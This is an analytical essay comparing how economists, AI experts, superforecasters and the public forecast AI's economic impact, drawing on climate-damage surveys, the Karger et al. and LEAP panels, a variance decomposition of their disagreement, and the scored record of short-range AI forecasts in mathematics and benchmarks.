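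Generalists had mixed results against these specialists. In May 2020, a panel of experts gave a median forecast of 256,000 American Covid-19 deaths by the end of the year, while users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave 197,000. The official count was about 380,000, so the experts were closer. However, Recchia and colleagues cite other Covid-19 questions on which practised forecasters appear to have beaten the modellers. Comparisons between people and mathematical models are also mixed. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarizes three earlier studies in which human forecasters tended to predict cases of flu or Covid-19 better than models did. In the two Covid-19 studies, however, combined model forecasts predicted deaths better than combined human forecasts, even when the researchers counted only self-described experts.

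In DellaVigna and Pope's study, online workers guessed the button-pressers' scores badly, mostly because they guessed too low for every group. But they ranked the groups as well as the academics did, and the ranking in their average forecast was almost perfect, with a correlation of 0.95 compared with the academics' 0.83. Knowing the numbers in a field helps most with estimating the size of an effect, so an outsider may correctly expect AI to affect translators before plumbers and still be far wrong about how many translators will lose their jobs.

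For transformative AI, this is a reason to treat an expert's statements about the present or past differently from their predictions, even within one field. A machine learning researcher can say what today's systems cost to run and where they fail, and an economist can say how long factories took to reorganise around electric motors. Outsiders often get such facts wrong, and a specialist can correct them in minutes. The studies above show a much smaller advantage for specialists in making predictions, such as what AI will be able to do in 2035 or whether firms will adopt it as slowly as they adopted electricity.

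### When experience turns into skill

Some experts do predict very well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain why some do and others don't. Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors in human judgment, and Klein had studied fire commanders who make good decisions in seconds without comparing options. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to provide reliable clues and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

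Chess players meet both conditions, because the rules never change and a bad move soon loses a piece. So do weather forecasters, because the same patterns of pressure and cloud recur and they learn the next day whether they were right. Burgman and colleagues point out that the feedback is also personal, since everyone knows who made the forecast. People who pick shares or predict distant political events meet neither condition, however long they have done the work. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert can be skilled at one part of a job and no better than a novice at another, and may feel equally sure about both.

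Long-range questions about AI fail the first condition because the meaning of the clues keeps changing. A particular score on a coding test might have corresponded to modest usefulness at work in 2024 and much greater usefulness in 2026, when systems could also run for hours on their own. Economists have seen many recessions but no transformation by AI, so they can't have learned which early signs of one matter.

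The second condition fails because forecasters learn the results too late. An economist who made a 15-year forecast at 30, and a new one each time the last came due, would learn from two or three results in a career. A machine learning engineer finds out within days whether a change to a training run worked, and may become very good at predicting such results, but gets no practice at predicting the economy of 2040.

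One round of feedback is not enough either. Some of the Forecasting Collaborative's teams revised their forecasts after seeing how accurate the first ones had been. The revised forecasts were much better than the first, but so were those of 34 teams that joined in November, by about the same amount. The improvement seems to have come from the six extra months of data that both groups had, not from the feedback.

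Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and a careful forecaster can use an explicit model instead. Recchia and colleagues also describe intelligence analysts who avoided overconfidence without ideal feedback. Across more than 3,500 real forecasts, the analysts were underconfident, perhaps because they were accountable for their mistakes. But any model of an unprecedented situation needs some numbers that can't come from data, so someone has to supply them by judgment. Those judgments differed widely when economists and natural scientists tried to estimate the cost of climate change.

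### The dispute over climate damage

Predicting how much global warming would reduce the world's output takes knowledge from more than one field, as predicting transformative AI does. Natural scientists know what heat does to crops, coasts and ecosystems, and economists know how farms and firms adjust to change.

The economist William Nordhaus interviewed 19 experts for *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994). He reported that their estimates varied enormously, with an equally enormous difference between mainstream economists and natural scientists. *Climate Change Policy* (Roughgarden and Schneider, 1999) sets out the answers of the 18 who gave estimates. On average, the natural scientists expected 3°C of warming by 2090 to reduce world output by 13 percent, environmental economists expected a 6.6 percent loss, and the remaining social scientists, most of them mainstream economists, expected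 a 1.5 percent loss.

The natural scientists' average comes from just two answers, 21 percent and 5 percent, and the environmental economists' average comes from three, two of which were below 2 percent. The median of all 18 answers was just under 2 percent. The scientist who answered 21 percent also expected 6°C of warming by 2090 to cost 62 percent of output. The survey shows that some natural scientists feared far worse damage than most economists did, but it can't show what natural scientists in general believed.

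The experts also counted different things as losses. Those who expected large losses tended to place more of them outside the national accounts, which record goods and services with a price. The loss of a species, for example, may not reduce measured output the way a flooded port does. An economist and an ecologist could therefore agree about every physical effect of warming and still give different percentages.

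The choice of expert changed the recommended carbon tax. In his own model of the climate and the economy, Nordhaus assumed that 3°C of warming would reduce output by 1.33 percent, and the model produced a recommended tax of about $5 per ton of carbon in 1995. When Roughgarden and Schneider ran the model with damage estimates drawn at random from the range of the surveyed experts' opinions, the median recommended tax was about $23 and the average about $40.

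Two decades later the economist Robert Pindyck ran a much larger survey. Howard and Sylvan (2016) describe his complaint that models like Nordhaus's depend too heavily on the opinions of the people who build them. He proposed asking many experts directly. For *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck 2018), a computer search identified 6,833 people who had written highly cited work on climate change. Pindyck asked them how much climate change would reduce world output in 2066 if governments took no further action. Each respondent estimated the whole effect of emissions on output, whichever part of it they had studied.

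Among the people who answered in full, 113 economists gave an average of 8.6 percent for 2066, and 220 climate scientists gave 12.1 percent. For 2150 the averages were 29 and 31.5 percent. The scientists were still more pessimistic, but the gap between the professions had become much smaller than the disagreement within them. Individual answers for 2066 ranged from 2 to 30 percent. Only about 9 percent of the people Pindyck contacted gave usable answers, and those most worried about climate change may have been the most willing to reply. Pindyck also acknowledged that some scientists might not have understood how economists measure output.

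The surveys suggest that economists' views moved towards those of the natural scientists. In 2015 the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University, surveyed economists who had published on climate change in leading journals. They expected 3°C of warming by 2090, the same scenario Nordhaus had used, to cost about 10 percent of world output. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) later surveyed 2,169 economists, and the 738 who replied widely agreed that cutting net emissions to zero by mid-century would probably be worth the cost.

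Some of this change may come from who was asked. Economists who publish on climate change are more like Nordhaus's environmental economists, who had already put the loss at 6.6 percent, than the mainstream economists, who put it at 1.5 percent. Compared with the environmental economists' estimate, the later one rose from about 7 percent to 10, a much smaller increase. Economists also had new evidence by then, including a 2012 study by Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken that linked hotter years to slower growth in poor countries. We can't tell whether natural scientists changed their estimates too, because two answers from the 1990s are too few to compare with 220 later ones.

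The economists' change of mind doesn't prove that the natural scientists were right, since both professions could be wrong. The year 2066 is still 40 years away, and waiting until then won't settle the question. The experts were estimating the difference between the world's actual output and what its output would have been without climate change. In 2066 statisticians will be able to measure actual output, but they will have to estimate output without climate change using a model, and economists and natural scientists may disagree about the model.

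Forecasts of how much AI will add to growth also can't be scored, because nobody will observe the economy that would have existed without AI. But forecasters can be scored on whether world output will rise by 30 percent in a single year before 2040, since anyone will be able to look up the total.

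## How far apart are economists, AI researchers and forecasters, and over what?

In the climate surveys, the gap between economists and natural scientists looked enormous when it was based on a handful of answers, but it shrank when Pindyck surveyed hundreds of people. Similarly, public forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from almost none to an economy that doubles every year, but when researchers asked economists, AI professionals and superforecasters the same questions, their typical answers were within about two percentage points of one another.

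Karger and colleagues ran the most detailed of these surveys from October 2025 to February 2026. They asked about the United States and separated two questions that people usually combine: how capable AI will become, and how AI of a given capability would affect the economy.

### Who answered

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, or 3 percent, completed the survey. After excluding those who did not meet their criteria, they had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 people who work on AI policy at American think tanks and similar organizations. They combined the last two groups as "AI experts", so about half of that group studies AI policy and doesn't build AI systems. They also surveyed 38 of the 54 superforecasters they invited and 401 members of the public.

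The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. The time and pay probably produced more careful answers than a ten-minute poll would have, but eight hours is a lot to ask of busy people. Nobel laureates and other famous economists made up 11 percent of the economists the researchers approached, but only 2 of the 69 in the final sample. The economists who took part were also younger, less cited and more often European than those who didn't. Adjusting for experience and region barely changed the results.

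Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student, handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, run laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells, and drive a taxi anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

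The descriptions covered only what AI could do, and the researchers reminded respondents that law, custom and technical difficulties might delay its use. Respondents then gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for reality. A 14 percent probability for the rapid scenario therefore means a 14 percent chance that it comes closest of the three, and the chance that everything in it comes true is probably lower.

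Finally, respondents forecast growth, employment and inequality with no conditions attached, and then again on the assumption that each scenario had happened.

### What the groups expect

Economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance on average, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The moderate and rapid scenarios together received 61 percent from economists, 62 percent from AI experts and 55 percent from superforecasters. The economists in this survey were about as optimistic about AI progress as the AI experts, despite economists' reputation for doubting that AI will improve much.

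The groups differed more over growth. The growth figures in the table are each group's median forecast for average annual US growth from 2045 to 2049. The "middle half" column leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of answers.

| Group | Median probability of the rapid scenario | Growth, no conditions | Growth if the rapid scenario happens | Middle half of answers for the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
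| Economists | 10% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% to 4.5% |
| AI experts | 15% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 3.1% to 10.0% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2.6% to 5.0% |
| General public | 19% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 3.1% to 7.0% |

Economists' and AI experts' forecasts of annual economic growth differ by half a percentage point when no conditions are attached. When both groups assume rapid AI progress, the gap grows to 1.8 points, between 3.5 and 5.3 percent. Over 20 years, an economy would double at the lower rate and nearly triple at the higher one. So the two groups differ mainly over what very capable AI would do to the economy, which is closer to the economists' subject than to the AI experts'.

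Neither forecast is close to explosive growth. If AI outdoes people at most tasks, the economists expect growth a little below the roughly 4.1 percent a year that the US averaged during the post-war boom, from 1951 to 1973. The AI experts' typical forecast is higher, but they disagree widely. A quarter of them expected 3.1 percent or less, and another quarter expected 10 percent or more.

All three expert groups expected similar falls in employment under the rapid scenario, with the share of adults working or looking for work dropping from about 62 percent to 54 or 55 percent by 2050. They disagreed about how widely people would use AI. Economists expected generative AI to assist with 62 percent of working hours by then, AI experts 60 percent, and superforecasters 33 percent. Superforecasters still forecast slightly faster growth than economists did, so the two groups must have different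 ideas of how AI use affects output.

Economists expected much from AI but little from the economy, and their written explanations most often mentioned delay. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity. Others cited an ageing population, falling immigration and trade wars, or the years it takes to build power stations and chip factories. Some thought AI might hurt growth by causing unrest or leading many people to leave the workforce. Karger and colleagues report that a number of economists doubted a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has, though the same argument in 1750 would have wrongly ruled out the growth rates that industrial countries later sustained.

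The economists' forecasts include an effect from AI. They expected total factor productivity to grow by 1.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, compared with about 1 percent now, an acceleration roughly as large as the one the information technology boom arguably produced in the late 1990s. Respondents in the top fifth of growth forecasts mostly gave a different reason, that AI would produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh everything else.

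### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger and longer project, LEAP, run by several of the same researchers. Since June 2025 they have sent monthly surveys to 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The project will last three years, so the organisers can track how opinions change and score each forecast when its date arrives.

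In the first three surveys, the four professional groups gave similar answers. The organisers compared pairs of professions 408 times on questions about AI's progress and found 32 statistically significant differences; about 20 would be expected by chance. Superforecasters also mostly agreed with the experts, and expected slightly less progress where they differed.

Experts disagreed much more within the groups than between them. A quarter of the experts thought that drugs AI had helped to discover would bring in at least half of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, and another quarter thought they would bring in less than a tenth. When people in the same profession differ that much, a panel of this size can detect only large differences between professions. Economists and engineers could therefore still differ moderately on average, although the result rules out the possibility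 that all economists are sceptics and all engineers are believers.

Computer scientists and economists did differ moderately on growth. In February 2026 the panel answered a short version of the survey by Karger and colleagues, this time with computer scientists as a separate group. Assuming the rapid scenario, the median computer scientist expected growth of 5 percent a year in the late 2020s, and the median economist expected 3 percent. The middle half of computer scientists' answers ran from 3.5 to 9.3 percent, and the middle half of economists' answers from 2.8 to 4.8 percent. The main survey grouped engineers with think-tank staff as "AI experts", so it may understate how much the people who build AI disagree with economists.

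The first LEAP report misstated what one of its figures measured. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that a rapid scenario would come closest to the truth in 2030. But the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario at the end of 2030. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, an expert who answered 23 percent might have thought it very unlikely that most of the panel would pick the rapid scenario. Readers pointed out the error within days, and the organisers changed the wording to say that experts expected 23 percent of panelists to choose it. Nobody can recover the experts' probabilities from the answers, so comparing the 23 percent with the economists' 14 percent doesn't show that the LEAP panel was more optimistic.

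The panel has since become more optimistic on questions that don't have this problem. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the organisers repeated a question from the first survey that asked people to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies. Electricity is an 8, a "technology of the century", and agriculture is a 9, a "technology of the millennium". According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average rating among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's hardly changed.

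The first survey used the printing press and the Industrial Revolution as examples of a level 9 technology, so level 9 and above is a reasonable proxy for transformative AI. In spring 2026 experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of reaching that level by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 31.5 percent. These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the panel's growth forecasts from February, when the typical expert gave only a 10 percent chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 6 percent. Both can be right only if AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did without raising growth much above the rate the United States reached in its best post-war years. Some people believe this, because much of what a technology changes never appears in the national accounts. Others may not have compared their two answers.

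The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence, which the organisers defined as AI that does at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every desk-based occupation better than a professional in the top tenth, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. Forecasts like these can quickly become outdated. While the survey was still open, METR published a result for an Anthropic model that was already within the range experts had predicted for the end of the year.

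### Cunningham's claim

Before any of these surveys, people usually studied the disagreement by comparing published forecasts. Cunningham did this and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, economists and AI researchers mostly agree on how an economy responds when machines take over more work, but differ over how much work machines will be able to take over, and when.

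Two papers in the collection, both co-written by the economist Anton Korinek, are good evidence that growth forecasts depend on the AI they assume. In the 2023 paper, with Martin Baily and Erik Brynjolfsson, AI makes knowledge workers about 30 percent more productive, which Cunningham lists as 2.8 extra percentage points of growth a year. In the 2024 paper, with Donghyun Suh, machines can do everything within 20 years, and growth reaches 18 percent. The papers differ most in how capable they assume AI will be. The lowest forecasts also assume the most limited AI. Economists at the International Monetary Fund, who estimated 0.2 extra points a year for Europe, looked only five years ahead because their method couldn't capture longer-run transformation.

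But some of the differences are about economics. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel took Acemoglu's formula, replaced its inputs with estimates based on their own reading of the research, and got 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's 0.07. Of those inputs, only the share of tasks that AI can affect concerns AI alone.

A published number may not be its author's opinion. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the Epoch simulation that produced 30 percent growth, didn't expect such growth over the next ten years. Comparing published figures shows how much the assumptions matter, but not what the same people would predict if they all assumed the same AI capabilities. Karger and colleagues asked people to make forecasts under such a shared assumption.

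### Splitting the disagreement into parts

The researchers measured disagreement with variance, the average squared distance of forecasts from their mean. Each respondent had given a probability for the rapid scenario and a range for growth with and without it. The researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this analysis. They combined the answers into one large distribution and divided its variance into four parts, two for uncertainty and two for disagreement.

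A made-up example in the paper's appendix shows how the division works. Forecaster A gives the rapid scenario a 40 percent chance, and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance, and expects growth of 6 percent if it happens and 2.4 percent if it doesn't. Both forecasters' growth estimates have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 otherwise.

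The average probability of the rapid scenario is 25 percent. A thinks it four times as likely as B does, so A's growth forecast for that scenario gets four times the weight, and expected growth in it is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6 percent. The same method gives expected growth of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24 percent outside the rapid scenario, a gap of 5.36 percentage points.

*Disagreement about which scenario will happen* depends on how far the two probabilities are from their average, which is 15 points each, and on how much the scenario matters to growth:

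0.15² × 5.36² = 0.65

*Uncertainty about which scenario will happen* is how unsure A and B each are. For a person who gives the scenario probability p, this is p × (1 − p), which is 0.24 for A and 0.09 for B, and so 0.165 on average:

0.165 × 5.36² = 4.74

*Disagreement within a scenario* is how much A and B differ about growth when they assume the same scenario. They differ by two points in the rapid case and by 0.4 points otherwise, which comes to 0.19 after weighting. *Uncertainty within a scenario* comes from the two standard deviations and equals 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47. The four parts add up to 6.05.

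The table compares each part's share of the total in this example with its share in the economists' actual forecasts of growth up to 2030.

| Part of the variance | A and B | Economists, growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario | 11% | 0.3% |

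Cunningham would be right about A and B, who disagree mostly about whether the rapid scenario will happen. But the real economists' disagreement about growth within a scenario was about 50 times as large as their disagreement about which scenario to expect. More than 80 percent of the variance came from individual economists being unsure of their own answers, rather than from disagreement between them.

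Among AI experts, disagreement within a scenario made up 31 percent of the variance in forecasts of economic growth in the late 2040s, and disagreement about which scenario would occur made up 0.4 percent. The pattern was the same for superforecasters and the public, and for every outcome from unemployment to household income. Karger and colleagues concluded that, contrary to Cunningham, experts disagree mainly about what AI would do to the economy.

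### How much the result can bear

The last row of the table would have been small almost regardless of what economists thought about AI. In the example, disagreement about the scenario added a variance of 0.15² × 5.36², which depends as much on the growth gap between scenarios as on how much the probabilities differ. The economists' answers imply that they expected growth to 2030 to be only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than otherwise, and that their probabilities typically differed from the average by about 8 percentage points. That gives 0.08² × 1² = 0.0064, or 0.3 percent of the total variance of about 2.2.

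Suppose the economists had disagreed about AI as strongly as possible, with 14 percent of them certain that the rapid scenario was coming and the rest certain that it wasn't. With the same one-point gap in growth, that disagreement would still have made up only about 5 percent of the variance, compared with 16.1 percent for disagreement within scenarios. At the economists' actual probabilities, the two kinds of disagreement would have been equal only if the economists had expected rapid AI to add about seven points to growth. When very capable AI arrives makes little difference to growth forecasts if people expect it to add one point, but almost all the difference if they expect it to add 20.

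Where the disagreement lies therefore depends on how strong an effect people expect, which is a question of economics. In that sense the calculation supports Karger and colleagues. The median economist, told to imagine AI that outperforms people at most tasks, said 3.5 percent. Some economists who model an economy where machines can do all the work get 18 percent or more. The second scenario assumes more capable AI, but it is hard to attribute the whole gap to that.

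The dates also bias the result towards a small role for the scenarios. The "2030" figures are forecasts of average growth from 2025 to 2029, but the scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030. Someone could be sure that the rapid scenario was coming and still expect little extra growth in the years before it arrived. The forecasts for 2045 to 2049 don't have that problem, but they extend well past the scenarios, which stop at 2030. Two economists may both assume slow progress until 2030, while one expects human-level AI in 2035 and the other never expects it. The method would count the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics.

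Karger and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. Each scenario bundles research, programming, creative work and robots, so two people who assume the rapid scenario may have different machines in mind. One may imagine AI just past the threshold and the other AI far beyond it. If so, some of the 16.1 percent is really disagreement about AI. The researchers think the effect was small because, judging by the written answers, people who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same way, assuming better software and worse robots.

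Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hid some disagreement about AI. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario less than a 17 percent chance, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. But their median growth forecasts to 2030 were close, at 2.0 percent for the slow scenario and 2.6 percent for the moderate one, so this disagreement can account for only about 1.5 percent of the variance, and separating the scenarios would not have changed the conclusion.

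Extreme views counted for less than they should have. The researchers treated any growth above 10 percent as 10 percent so that a few very high forecasts would not dominate the variance. This hardly affected the economists' figures to 2030, but the AI experts' combined forecasts reached that limit in both periods. They also had to leave out people whose answers were mathematically inconsistent, which for growth to 2030 meant 7 percent of economists and 22 percent of AI experts. Answers could be inconsistent if someone gave the rapid scenario a high probability but gave a narrow range for growth overall, so the people left out may have included some who thought the scenario mattered a great deal.

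The survey showed charts of past growth beside the questions, and the researchers suspect that this pulled forecasts towards historical rates. Respondents may also have found it hard to take the rapid scenario at face value. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) wrote of working on the economics of AI for two years without ever really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything humans can. On reflection, Cunningham concluded that "things would go bananas". Economists who spent a few hours on the survey may not have thought this through either. If so, their forecasts for the rapid scenario are partly forecasts of a milder one, and the growth gap between scenarios is smaller than it would be on full reflection.

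The main survey's 3 percent response rate matters less than it might seem, because a differently recruited panel gave the same growth forecast. In the February 2026 LEAP survey, which had some of the same organisers, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, double the figure in the main survey, but forecast the same 2.5 percent growth to 2030. Within the main survey, economists who gave the rapid scenario a higher probability forecast only slightly higher growth. These comparisons are the better evidence that economists' growth forecasts depend little on how optimistic they are about AI, because they don't rely on the variance formula or the 10 percent limit.

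Cunningham's explanation still fits the published forecasts, which rest on very different assumptions about AI. But a typical economist and a typical AI expert expect similar progress and differ over its effects. A forecaster should therefore ask every expert for both the chance of a given capability and the growth that would follow from it, because a growth forecast alone doesn't show which of the two made it high or low.

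### Why famous forecasters are further apart than their professions

The professions are two points apart at most, yet the people who speak for them in public are much further apart. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists several predictions from inside the AI industry. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner writes in "Situational Awareness" that growth could reach 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice. If the economy doubled every year, growth would be 100 percent. Acemoglu's figure, at the other end, is 0.07 points.

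Economists and AI researchers can seem further apart than they are, partly because a small difference in average views produces a large difference at the extremes. Suppose that economists expect 3 percent growth on average and AI researchers 4 percent, and that views in both professions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. The two distributions mostly overlap. But about 10 in 1,000 economists would expect growth above 10 percent, compared with about 23 in 1,000 AI researchers. A journalist looking for someone who expects an economic explosion would have more than twice as many AI researchers to choose from, and one looking for someone who expects no effect would more often find an economist. Readers then see these extremes and mistake them for the typical views of each profession.

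The panels also contain few famous people. The main survey included two well-known economists, and it sampled research and engineering staff at AI companies at random, which is a good way to learn what engineers think but is unlikely to reach chief executives. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry members worked for one of the five leading companies. The panel's industry group did not stand out from the other professions, so laboratory heads may be more optimistic than many of their employees, although 20 people are too few to show this.

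Some of the difference arises because Amodei and Aschenbrenner said what AI *could* do, whereas survey respondents are asked for a median forecast, the outcome that is as likely to be too high as too low. An economist who forecasts 3.5 percent growth, with a one in ten chance of more than 7, could agree that 10 percent is possible. Murphy and colleagues quote another of Amodei's figures, growth of 20 percent a year in the developing world, but Amodei called that a "dream scenario", so it isn't comparable with a median forecast.

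Laboratory heads and the panels do disagree widely about AI, though. Murphy and colleagues found that heads of leading laboratories expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while the median LEAP expert has since put artificial general intelligence in 2050. Cunningham's claim describes this dispute well but doesn't describe the one between economists and AI experts on the same panel.

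Medians also don't show which panelists agree with the laboratory heads. One superforecaster in the main survey, who blogs as Bayesian Investor (2026), gave the rapid scenario a 49 percent chance, the highest of any superforecaster, and forecast that the US economy would grow 32 percent a year between 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2.5 percent, and it would have been the same if this one had answered 6 percent. Estimating the chance of explosive growth therefore requires knowing how many people in each group expect it, and the groups differ much more on that than on their medians.

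## Whose forecasts about AI have proved accurate?

Since 2022, researchers have collected shorter-range forecasts about AI from experts, superforecasters and the public, on topics such as test scores, company revenue and how long programmers take to finish a task. Enough of the outcomes are now known to compare the groups' accuracy, though forecasts of economic growth in the 2040s cannot be scored yet.

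### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about 2100, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had known answers.

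Four of them concerned AI's abilities. Three were about benchmarks: MATH, a set of school competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. The fourth was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

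| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The percentages are hard to judge on their own because a forecaster who spreads probability over many possible scores can't give much to any one. But both groups faced the same questions, and the experts gave the actual results two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

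Across all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

The experts' forecasts about climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tons and experts 0.60 million.

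The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Some of their advantage on AI may have come from a general tendency to expect rapid progress in their own field. Half a dozen questions are too few to separate that tendency from real insight.

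Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or things that change slowly. The median of all the participants' forecasts scored about one standard deviation better than the typical individual. That gain was much larger than the gain from choosing the better group, but the median still did not beat trend extrapolation. Educated members of the public scored only about as well as a participant in the bottom 3 percent.

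Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the distant future. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert estimated a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that would kill at least a tenth of humanity, and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 9 percent and 1 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views, although participants had an incentive to persuade each other.

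The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters were no more or less likely than inaccurate ones to be alarmed about 2100. Short-range accuracy therefore did not show whose long-range views to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would.

### Mathematics

Forecasters made some of their largest errors about mathematics, and working in mathematics or AI seems to have done little to prevent them. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered prizes for these seven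 problems since 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one at the time of the survey. In June 2025 the institute's president said that AI was very far from having anything serious to say about any of the others.

LEAP, the monthly panel of experts and superforecasters, addressed the same subject in August and September 2025. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20 percent chance by 2030 and a 60 percent chance by 2040. Computer scientists, industry staff, economists, policy specialists, superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers.

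About a year later, in September 2026, AI produced an apparent solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, although formal validation could take several years. In early October, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that 63 percent of the 372 results were full solutions and another 27 percent solved special cases. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, on 20 November.

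The median LEAP forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are close to what the historical rate of solutions alone would predict. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4 percent a year. If that rate continued after September 2025, the chance of another solution would be about 9 percent by the end of 2027, 19 percent by the end of 2030 and 46 percent by the end of 2040. Some respondents cited the slow historical record. Whether or not the median expert reasoned this way, the forecast for the next five years implied that AI would make the problems almost no easier to solve.

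A forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1.62, close to the worst possible score of 2. But some of the forecasts may have been low for reasons other than doubts about AI. The institute must wait at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and several respondents thought this delay ruled out the earlier dates whatever AI could do. Others disagreed about how much help counts as substantial.

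Many sceptics made a reasonable argument that turned out to be wrong. One mathematician wrote that gifted school students can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Another specialist thought AI could get only those new results that top mathematicians would find very easy. The quarter of experts who gave at least a 50 percent chance by 2030 more often pointed to rapidly rising test scores and to computers' ability to check mathematical work. They also took seriously a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that a problem was close to being solved, which the sceptics mostly ignored or dismissed.

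The same split appeared in forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score was 2 percent until late December 2024, when an OpenAI model reached 24 percent. Fewer than a quarter of LEAP's experts expected models to master the benchmark by the end of 2030. By September 2026, the top score was 94 percent. Todd, a panel member who was more optimistic than most, had forecast 32 percent for the end of 2026 and 97 percent for 2030.

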